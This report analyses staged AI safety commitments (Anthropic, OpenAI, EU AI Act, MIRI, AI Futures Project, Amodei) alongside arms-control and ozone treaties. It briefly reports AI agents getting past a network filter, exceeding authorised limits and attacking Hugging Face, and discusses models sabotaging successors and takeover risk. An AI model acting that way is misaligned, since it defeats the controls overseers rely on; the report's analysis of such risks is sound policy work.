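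At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole do more, with each developer making a strong argument that even users backed by leading states, or malicious employees with full access, would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has not promised to make that argument alone. So when the level arrived, the company could partly show that it had met its own goals, but it had already said it might not be able to meet the final standard.

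### OpenAI and critical cyber capabilities

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also dropped its references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund guessed that Anthropic no longer thought cyberattacks likely to be catastrophic. In April 2026, two months later, the company restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House then considered requiring a review of such models before release. Its June order only set up a voluntary scheme.

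OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did have cyber thresholds. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cyber as a precaution, according to its system card. The framework already set safeguard and security standards for High models, so OpenAI knew what it had to apply.

OpenAI had much less prepared for the Critical threshold. Version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, does not describe the safeguards that a Critical model needs during development. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This default is better than having no rule, because OpenAI has to define the missing safeguards before it can continue.

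The default took effect on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's account, *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later.

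The safeguards on release were substantial. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The pauses probably set OpenAI back somewhat, but they were partial and lasted weeks, whereas the framework described halting development until a standard existed. OpenAI itself decided when its controls were good enough, and restarted the large training run four days before it formally classified the model as Critical.

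OpenAI's internal controls were less ready than its customer-facing ones. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

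According to Axios, OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since finished a new version that describes the safeguards for a Critical model.

### The delay to Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets credit. Their providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and ensure appropriate accuracy and security. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

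An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

The main official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The Act states its duties in general terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and European standards bodies were supposed to supply the detail engineers need. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted emergency measures to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026, several months after the duties were due to begin. When the Commission proposed the delay that November, it also blamed late guidance and governments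 that had not yet named the authorities to enforce the law.

The Commission first wanted the duties to apply six months after it confirmed that the standards and other aids were available, or twelve months after for AI in regulated products. The latest possible start dates were December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The final law dropped the condition and made these the fixed start dates.

Those intervals allow a rough estimate of how much of the delay comes from waiting for the standards. If the main standards arrive at the end of 2026 and companies need six months to adopt them, the first duties could start at the end of June 2027, 11 months late, while the law allows a delay of 16 months. For AI in products, a twelve-month interval after the standards arrive would put the start at the end of 2027, five months late, while the law allows 12. The remaining time could be a sensible margin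 for further delays, since these standards have been late before.

The proposed delay could also reflect politics. The heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, when many of the same problems with the standards were already known, and the Commission refused. Four months later it proposed a delay as part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules for business. The standards are also voluntary, so companies may show compliance in other ways, and the Commission can write substitute specifications when standards are late.

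The EU kept the start date for the Act's rules on general-purpose models, even though the code of practice explaining them was late. The code was due in May 2025 and appeared in July, about three weeks before the rules took effect. Companies had little time to read it, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. Late guidance therefore does not always require postponing the law, although a two-month delay is easier to manage than one of more than a year.

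### The missing support, case by case

| Case | Definition | Way to measure | Technical means | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul frameworks, February 2025 | Partly missing: 8 of 16 original signatories had capability thresholds | Mostly missing | Varied by company | Missing |
| Anthropic, ASL-3, May 2025 | Ready, though narrowed that month | Uncertain, so Anthropic acted as a precaution | Ready | The company itself |
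| Anthropic, ASL-4 and above | Mostly missing | Weak | Missing for the strictest security | The company itself |
| Anthropic, automated research, November 2026 | Present, but revised in July | Disputed | Partly ready | The company itself, with an outside review |
| OpenAI, Critical in cyber, September 2026 | Capability defined in advance; safeguards not | Uncertain in August | Ready for release; weak during training | The company itself |
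| EU high-risk duties, August 2026 | General duties ready; detailed standards late | Late, with the standards | Not the stated problem | Partly missing: some authorities not yet named |

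## What did staged limits achieve in earlier treaties?

The companies and lawmakers in the AI cases could rewrite their own rules when a deadline arrived, but governments that sign a treaty need each other's consent to change it. Five older agreements on weapons, chemicals and uranium show what happened when governments tried to keep to a timetable over many years.

### Nuclear missiles: START I and the Moscow Treaty

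The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991. It limited heavy bombers and the long-range nuclear missiles that each side had deployed on land and on submarines. The State Department's *START Treaty* gives the limits in three stages, timed from the treaty's entry into force. Each side could have no more than 2,100 missiles and bombers and 9,150 warheads after three years, 1,900 and 7,950 after five years, and 1,600 and 6,000 after seven.

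The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing, and the treaty entered into force only in December 1994, once Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had taken on its obligations.

| Date | Ceiling on missiles and bombers | US / former Soviet Union | Ceiling on warheads | US / former Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing, 1991 | None | 2,246 / 2,500 | None | 10,563 / 10,271 |
| Entry into force, December 1994 | None yet | 1,838 / 1,956 | None yet | 8,824 / 9,568 |
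| July 1997 | 2,100 from December | 1,505 / 1,644 | 9,150 from December | 7,957 / 7,946 |
| December 2001 | 1,600 | 1,238 / 1,136 | 6,000 | 5,949 / 5,518 |

The figures for 1991 and 1997 come from an official fact sheet, FAS's *START Treaty* (1997). The 1994 figures and the American total for 2001 come from the State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001). Russia reported its own 2001 totals in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

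When the treaty took effect in 1994, American forces were already below both of the first ceilings, and the former Soviet states had only 418 warheads to remove in three years. Negotiators had set the ceilings with the arsenals of 1991 in mind, and both sides had kept cutting before the treaty took effect. The first ceilings can therefore have caused little of the reduction, although the 1997 fact sheet called the first phase a major success. The final warhead ceiling was tighter, since the United States finished only 51 warheads below it.

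Even so, about a year before the final deadline, a senior American official told International Information Programs, a US government news service, that the limits were "obviously too high". The two governments had already agreed on lower limits in START II, signed in 1993, which would have cut each side to 3,500 warheads. According to Bleek, in *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions*, that treaty never entered into force, largely because of a dispute over American missile defences. A planned third treaty with a limit of 2,500 got no further than a framework. The two sides therefore completed every step in START I on time, but did not complete either of the later steps, which needed new treaties. An AI agreement that leaves its second stage to later talks also risks never putting that stage into effect.

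START I also needed rules for counting, because an inspector cannot easily see how many warheads are inside a missile. The parties assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads and multiplied it by the number of missiles of that type. A new type counted for at least as many warheads as its owner had flight-tested on it. A new silo counted as holding a missile once its concrete had been poured or a year after digging began, whichever came first. Both sides exchanged data every six months. Over the first seven years, the United States carried out 335 inspections and Russia 243, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*.

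The treaty's counting rules could be checked, but the totals they gave were not exact. An American B-2 bomber could carry 16 bombs but counted as one warhead. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* put the American force of July 2009 at 5,916 warheads under these rules, and at more than 7,000 if every weapon the B-52 and B-2 bombers could carry was counted. The two sides also did not have to destroy the warheads they took off their missiles. Bleek reported estimates of more than 5,000 American warheads in reserve at the end of 2001, and more than 13,000 Russian ones in storage.

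The Moscow Treaty of 2002 required the United States and Russia to reduce their strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each by 31 December 2012. It set no interim limits, so either side could slow or stop its reductions, or even add warheads, for most of the ten years without breaking the treaty. The treaty also did not define a strategic warhead, and either side could withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason.

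The treaty expired on the same day as the deadline for meeting its limit, so the limit would have bound the two governments for only one day unless they extended the treaty. It had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I, which were due to end in December 2009, three years before the deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials expected the treaty's joint commission to work out further checks, but it never did.

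Both countries still reduced their forces. The United States reached 2,200 warheads by February 2009, more than three years early, while outside experts put Russia at close to 2,600 in January 2010, according to NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks. New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in February 2011, so neither side's compliance was tested at the final deadline. The reductions are weak evidence for the treaty's design, because President Bush had announced the American cut before the talks began, and Russia was retiring old missiles faster than it could build new ones. The treaty therefore had little "depth", the term used in the dispute over compliance for how far a treaty changes what states would have done without it.

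The Moscow Treaty provided no way to tell in 2007 whether a party was on course. Under START I, a government could compare its rival's declared total with a ceiling at three fixed points and send inspectors to check. This was useful even when the ceiling was easy to meet.

Some of this carries over to computing hardware. Inspectors could count each data centre at the maximum capacity of its chips, much as START I assigned each missile a number of warheads, so they would not have to monitor every training run. They could also count data centres still under construction. But negotiators would have to agree on the counting rule before the limit, because the total depends on the rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists observed in *Verification of New START* that the same American force in July 2009 came to more than 5,900 warheads under START I and fewer than 2,200 under the Moscow Treaty. Counting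 does not carry over to rules for how a model must behave, because inspectors have no unit to count.

Limits could lapse even after countries had met the final step. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but the pandemic halted the inspections in 2020 and the war in Ukraine disrupted them further, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). When the treaty expired in February 2026, the two countries had no limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Trump wants China in any new treaty, but China objects that its arsenal is much smaller.

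### Chemical weapons: a deadline that depended on factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, requires its members to destroy all their chemical weapons. For the most dangerous category, which includes nerve agents and mustard gas, its verification annex required them to destroy 1% of their stocks within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and everything within ten. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the world's declared stocks.

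| Share destroyed | Original deadline | United States reached it | Russia reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | Before the deadline | April 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | July 2001 | April 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | June 2007 | November 2009 |
| 100% | April 2007 | July 2023 | September 2017 |

Performance on the early targets did not predict whether the United States or Russia would finish first. Russia missed the first target by three years but finished nearly six years before the United States, which met the first two targets early and finished last.

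Burning or neutralising nerve agent requires a specialised plant, which takes years to design, license and build. The United States had been running an incinerator on Johnston Atoll, a remote Pacific island, since 1990, so it needed little new capacity to meet the 1% and 20% targets. The last tenth of its stockpile was in Colorado and Kentucky, where residents opposed incinerators. In 1996 Congress barred spending on incinerators at those two sites until officials had studied other methods. The plants that eventually neutralised these weapons with chemicals did not start operating until the second half of the 2010s. This fits the pattern of making the easiest cuts first, although the obstacle to the later cuts was mostly getting consent and permits, since the chemistry was well understood.

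Russia, by contrast, had no full-scale plant when the convention began, and little money to build one. Its first plant, at Gorny, opened in December 2002, and Russia had destroyed 1% of its stockpile within about four months. Foreign governments helped pay for some of the six plants that followed, and the United States put about $1 billion into the one at Shchuchye. Once the plants were running, the percentage destroyed rose quickly.

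The drafters had foreseen this to some extent. Besides the percentages, the annex required each possessor to finish testing its first destruction plant within two years. This was a readiness milestone as this report uses the term, and Russia had clearly missed it by 1999, eight years before the final deadline. The warning helped bring in foreign funding, but too late to keep destruction on schedule.

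A member that could not reach an interim percentage on time could ask the other members to move the date. Russia did this for all three interim deadlines and then met each revised date. The United States did it for the 45% step. But the annex did not allow the final deadline to be extended beyond April 2012. Both countries received the full five-year extension and missed the new deadline, the United States with about a tenth of its stock left and Russia with more than a third.

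The treaty allowed no further extension, and the other members did not want to penalise two countries that were visibly building destruction plants and destroying weapons under inspection. In December 2011 they voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let both continue. Each country had to name a completion date, submit a detailed plan and report its progress regularly. Both did destroy their stocks, as inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed, though critics could fairly call the arrangement a tolerated breach.

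The percentages covered only the stocks a country declared, so a country could destroy 100% of them and still have chemical weapons. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, someone attacked a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Inspectors identified the chemical but did not say who had made it. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes after joining the treaty in 2013, but used sarin in 2017, according to later international investigations.

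The lesson about plants applies directly to safeguards that need construction or slow engineering work. A data centre that can resist a hostile intelligence service will take years to build, so a treaty could reasonably require a working pilot long before the full standard applies. The lesson applies less well to the control of very capable models. In 1997 chemists already knew how to destroy every agent on the list, so the drafters could estimate how long destruction would take, though their estimates were too optimistic. Nobody yet knows which method would keep a very capable model under reliable control, so the drafters of an AI treaty can't estimate how long it would take to put in place.

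### Ozone: steps that became stricter

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. Its modest first limits required richer countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below it from mid-1998.

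The parties soon replaced those first steps with stricter ones. In 1990 they set a complete phase-out for 2000, and in 1992 they moved it forward to 1996. Poorer countries with low consumption had longer. Their freeze began in 1999, followed by cuts of 50% by 2005, 85% by 2007 and 100% by 2010.

Several rules let the parties tighten the schedule so quickly. The parties must review their controls at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientists, engineers and economists. They can then speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, by vote if they fail to reach consensus, and the change binds every party without further ratification. Adding a chemical requires a formal amendment, which each state can accept or refuse. Since 1990 a fund has paid poorer countries more than $4 billion for the extra cost of switching. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with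 countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join.

The treaty could not have achieved its final step if industry had found no substitutes for CFCs. In 1987, several important uses had no commercial substitute. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 and resumed in 1986, when regulation began to seem likely. Companies moved fast once the treaty guaranteed a market. Refrigerator and car makers switched to HFC-134a, which cools well but contains no chlorine, the element that destroys ozone. Many electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning, and some saved money.

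The parties made exceptions where no substitute was ready. People with asthma depended on inhalers that used CFCs as a propellant, so the parties approved limited quantities each year after the 1996 deadline until manufacturers had redesigned the product. A technical panel examined each request. The HFCs that replaced CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, a problem the parties had not addressed in the original protocol. In 2016 they agreed to phase down HFCs as well.

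The best-known compliance failure came after the last step of the phase-out. By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which had been widely used to make foam. In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half or more of the increase to two provinces in eastern China. Chinese authorities raided factories and tightened controls, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

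Air monitoring, rather than inspection, revealed the increase in CFC-11 emissions. CFC-11 mixes through the atmosphere, so a few stations can estimate the world's total emissions. Even so, the increase went on for about six years before anyone published it. An AI agreement would have no comparable global measurement. Electricity use and chip sales might reveal a very large secret data centre, but no outside station could detect a dangerous model running on a few machines.

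The comparison with AI is weakest on substitutes, because an AI model's useful ability and its dangerous one are often the same. Chemists could remove the chlorine from CFCs and keep the cooling that customers wanted. But a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so a developer cannot simply remove the harmful part and sell the rest. It is still reasonable to hope that a firm date would make AI developers look harder for safe methods, as it made DuPont look for new coolants.

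### Iran: limits with an end date

In July 2015, Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Its tightest limits applied first and were due to lapse, whereas the other agreements were meant to become stricter.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the type that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise this share, a process called enrichment. Power stations typically use uranium at 3% to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. The main limits were these:

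| Subject | Limit | Planned duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg, measured as uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | Inspectors' access to production | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | Inspectors' access to supplies | 25 years |

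Negotiators chose these figures as a set so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal. The limits on the uranium stockpile and the number of centrifuges mattered just as much as the 3.67% enrichment limit, because enriching natural uranium to about 4% takes roughly two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. Enriching it to 20% takes about nine-tenths.

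The record is fairly clear that Iran kept these limits while the deal was fully in force. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had daily access to the main sites, repeatedly reported that Iran was carrying out its commitments. Iran slightly exceeded a separate limit of 130 tonnes on heavy water twice in 2016, and it sent the surplus abroad. After President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, the agency's director general confirmed that Iran was still implementing the deal.

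Trump objected that Iran could comply fully with the deal and still end up close to a bomb. Once the limits lapsed, it could legally install thousands of better centrifuges, build up a large stock of enriched uranium, and cut the time needed to produce enough for a bomb from a year to weeks. Israel's government made the same case. On this view, lifting sanctions rewarded Iran for waiting.

The deal's supporters replied that some obligations had no end date, including Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons and its duties to the IAEA as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran also agreed to seek ratification of a protocol giving inspectors wider access. Supporters argued that if Iran moved towards a weapon in the 2030s, other governments would have the same options as in 2015 and would know far more about its programme. They also pointed out that because Iran had refused a permanent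 limit, the realistic alternative to a temporary one was no limit.

Both sides could accept every inspection report and still disagree, because they were arguing about what would happen after the numerical limits expired. Only a condition stated in words would then remain, as in the invented pact between Northland and Southland. For Iran, the condition was a peaceful programme, and the deal provided a way to judge this, through a formal IAEA conclusion that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. But the next stage of the deal, in which several sanctions would end permanently, would begin after eight years even if the agency had not reached that conclusion, or earlier if it had.

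The agreement broke down before the argument could be tested. A year after the American withdrawal, Iran began to exceed the limits, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%. By mid-2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had more than 400 kg at that level. The United Nations restored its sanctions that September. These figures are consistent with the views of both supporters and opponents. Supporters see proof that the limits worked while both sides kept them, and opponents see how quickly Iran could move once it chose to, which is what they had feared for the 2030s.

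Of the five agreements, the Iran nuclear deal is probably the closest to a cap on AI training. Its negotiators sought to gain time by limiting inputs that inspectors could measure, for a technology that also has ordinary uses. They also faced a version of algorithmic progress, because newer centrifuges enrich uranium several times as fast as the oldest type. They therefore limited research on the newer machines as well as the number in use, much as MIRI's draft treaty pairs its compute cap with a ban on some research. But Iran would have had to build and install the better machines where inspectors could see them, whereas an AI developer can run a better training method on chips it already owns.

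### What the treaties did not have to deal with

A ceiling of 6,000 warheads allowed about as much destruction in 2001 as in 1994. Missiles did become more accurate, but the effect was small compared with what software progress can do to a compute cap. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the slowest of the rates used earlier for compute caps. Over START I's seven years, it would fall by a factor of 3⁷, or about 2,200. To hold capability steady, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 4.6 × 10²⁰. No inspectorate could police a cap that low, because a single H100 chip could supply that much compute in about five days.

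The Montreal Protocol suggests a partial answer. Its parties weighted each chemical's tonnage by its effect on ozone, so a tonne of one fire-fighting gas counts for ten times as much as a tonne of CFC-11. Governments could weight compute in a similar way, so that a training run using better methods counted for more. The factor would be harder to set for compute than for gases, because chemists can measure a gas's effect on ozone and the result stays much the same. Researchers already disagree widely about how much training efficiency improves each year, and they would argue again over each new method.

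It is also harder to verify the destruction of an AI model than that of a bomber. The United States cut up retired B-52 bombers with a giant blade and left the pieces in the open for months so that Russian satellites could photograph them. A developer can delete a model's weights in front of an inspector, but the inspector cannot know whether a copy exists elsewhere.

Missing a deadline could be more serious for AI safeguards than it was for chemical weapons. Apart from leaks and decay, the chemical weapons that the United States destroyed in 2023 had not changed since it declared them in 1997. They had been kept in guarded bunkers, which is one reason the other treaty members could be patient when the United States missed its deadline by 11 years. An AI safeguard that arrived even two years late would have to work on models far more capable than the ones its designers had in mind.

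## What staged agreements on frontier AI have been proposed?

Researchers and company leaders have published several staged plans for frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. Most describe the stages in much more detail than the conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Those conditions matter because a late safeguard does less harm if the next stage has to wait for it.

### MIRI's path to a halt

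MIRI's draft treaty, which caps training compute, describes an end state that governments are far from agreeing to. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues imagine six stages through which the United States and China might reach that state and eventually leave it. The gaps in this scenario show what negotiators would have to add, though it would be unfair to treat them as drafting errors, since Scher and colleagues call it "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

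| Stage | What governments do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | Promise not to strike first at critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks; begin tracking chips and developing verification methods | None stated |
| 2. Transparency | Exchange yearly confidential reports on important systems and data centres; announce training runs and deployments above "agreed thresholds" | None stated |
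| 3. Commitments | Negotiate the compute cap, chip monitoring and research limits; test ways to verify what chips are doing | Implied: a finished text and working verification |
| 4. Halt | Put the treaty into effect | None stated |
| 5. Preparation | Work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), misuse, economic disruption and concentration of power | Implied: solutions to these problems |
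| 6. Development | Build superintelligence using those solutions | Last stage |

The "agreed thresholds" in the second stage have no numbers yet, and much has to happen before anyone can set them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said that even for a simple incident notice, both governments would first have to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. The United States still has no federal rule requiring such reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. If he is right, the second stage is a long way off, even though it sets no limits.

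The third stage has something close to a readiness milestone, because the two governments would test chip verification before the cap depended on it. But the appendix does not give a pass mark. If inspectors correctly identified what 90% of the chips were running, the governments might disagree about whether the test had been passed, since the remaining 10% could be enough for a prohibited run.

Ending the halt is harder still. MIRI's conditions include an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Nobody has defined how many experts make a consensus, or what evidence they should have seen. Unlike the negotiators in the invented pact between Northland and Southland, MIRI has considered what happens if the final condition proves unusable, and it would keep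 the cap in place. The treaty has no end date, and MIRI expects the halt might last decades.

The thresholds could still change during that time. A technical body would test models trained under the cap to see whether the thresholds needed revising, and all parties would meet every three years to review the treaty. Amendments would need consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore block any amendment, whether it loosened the thresholds prematurely or tightened them.

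### The AI Futures Project's options for American rules

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, published four options, which it calls tentative, for doing this within the United States. They range from the simplest to the one the group thinks would work best if the government could carry it out well.

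The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on training, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until the government had set up rules that let training resume safely. Companies could prepare by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

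The next option would reserve at least 70% of each company's computing for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the group would have companies publish the results and most of the code from work done with the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay for all the computing, and its competitors would benefit from the published work.

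Some safety research also makes models more capable. The group's modelling assumes that this spillover is equivalent to another 5% of computing, so capability work would progress as if it had 10%. The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities, and would rise once the published work seemed to advance safety without advancing capabilities too much. This condition is sensible, but the group does not say how to measure either kind of progress. The initial limit on capability work would also be fairly loose. If the 70% minimum already applied, companies would have 25% of their computing left for capability work, five times the share they would have later.

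The group identified several ways companies could get around these minimums. One could sell computing power to an outside firm, which would use it to produce training data and sell the data back. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Companies might also keep their best code out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to the models that matter.

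Instead of dividing up computing, the group suggests, the government could require that any model used to help with AI research have finished training at least nine months earlier. This would keep the newest model from helping to train its successor, which it might otherwise sabotage or shape to its own goals. The public would also have some experience with a model before its developer used it to speed up research.

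The rule has more effect when progress is fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate that Faisal reported, the newest model's horizon is about 5.7 times as long as that of a nine-month-old model. If they double once a year, it is only about 1.7 times as long. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development would therefore give up little by accepting the rule, and the group considers this an advantage. Auditors would still have to decide what counts as helping with AI research, and if safety work were exempt, companies could relabel other projects as safety work.

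### A limit of 1% a month

The most ambitious of the four options would limit risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would average their estimates. The group gives an example limit of 1% per company per month. It points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, so 1% a month is an enormous risk by ordinary standards.

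The figure comes from a worked example in which AI, at full speed, would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually every mental task. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period would be 75%. Careful regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group then spreads the 40% over three companies to get roughly 1% a month each.

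It does not say how long the slower period would last, and the result depends heavily on this. If each company in each month has a separate 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the total over 18 months is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

That is close to the group's 40%, so the group probably had about 18 months in mind. But the rules are meant to lengthen this period. The group thinks American action alone could add about a year, which would bring the total to 30 months.

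| Length of the period | Total risk at 1% a month per company | Monthly limit that keeps the total at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |
| 36 months | 66% | 0.47% |

A company that stays within its monthly limit for 30 months could therefore take part in a slowdown that removes less than half of the risk it was meant to remove. The group's figures are illustrative, and it expects the risk to be lower in the early months. Even so, the government would need to set a total for the whole period and derive the monthly limit from it, because a monthly limit alone does not cap the total.

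The group prefers this option because constant shares of computing provide most of their extra time early, when models are weaker. It would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models can help with safety research. A risk limit also rewards a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaves, whereas a computing limit only slows the company down.

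The paper raises serious objections to the proposal it favours. The proposal needs competent assessors, and companies will press them for low estimates. Assessing one company's risk for a few months at a time may miss the danger that a rival steals or copies its model, and gives the company little reason to fund research whose benefits come years later. A government could also punish a company it dislikes by pressuring the assessors, and it would be hard to prove that their judgement was biased. Evidence that a company broke a rule on computing shares would be much clearer.

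The starting point is a capability level called Automated Coder, at which companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Group members' median estimates for its arrival range from 2027 to 2030. All want to begin moderate trials immediately, but they disagree about whether aggressive limits would already help.

Competition with China limits the time available for the whole sequence. The group estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn much from American models and methods. A year is little time to pause, set up auditors, try out computing shares and then build a trustworthy system of risk assessment. Unless China adopted similar rules, the United States might well have to speed up again before it reached the last option.

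### Plan A

AI Futures Project's longer plan, *AI 2040*, is a scenario offered as a recommendation. It starts from an agreement between countries, and the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the scenario, explains that development pauses in the mid-2030s, at the level where AI outperforms top human experts. Before then, governments use tradable permits for computing to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Safety work is also staged, beginning with separately trained AI systems that monitor one another while teams of people try to defeat the defences.

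MIRI wants to stop sooner, before any model can automate AI research, because such a model could quickly help build a much more dangerous one. The AI Futures Project accepts more danger in return for the help of very capable models during the pause. Which approach is better depends largely on whether people could trust those models' work on safety. If they could, a decade with the models' help might achieve far more than a decade without it, but otherwise governments would have stopped after the step they most needed to prevent.

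A long pause is also risky because computing hardware that companies are barred from using for training accumulates. If the agreement collapses, they can use all of it at once. The group worries that AI could then advance faster than if nobody had paused, and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a deterrent.

### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that he had become convinced over the preceding months that investing in safety was no longer enough, because work to prevent harm needed time to keep up.

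The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where competition law or other rules made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with the rest of the world. Amodei thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if companies used them well.

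He would let companies continue training, but they should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and the evaluators should confirm that they have done so. In effect, this creates checkpoints tied to models' demonstrated capabilities. A company whose model reaches a new level of capability would wait at that level until its safeguards had caught up. The advantage over a timetable is that a sudden jump in capability triggers a check at once, while a year of slow progress doesn't trigger one.

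A limit on the rate of progress, however, needs a way to measure the rate. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was too uncertain to show whether the pace had doubled, so it could not have been used to determine whether the company was breaking a limit set at that level. The word "unchecked" is also ambiguous, since a company could claim its progress was checked as soon as evaluators had looked at it, whatever they found.

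Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents the five principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. thezvi is not persuaded by the strategy behind them. Anthropic hopes its example will draw other companies towards better practices, but it stays in the race to superintelligence to set that example. If even its best practices are "woefully inadequate", as thezvi believes, setting an example does not make up for staying in the race.

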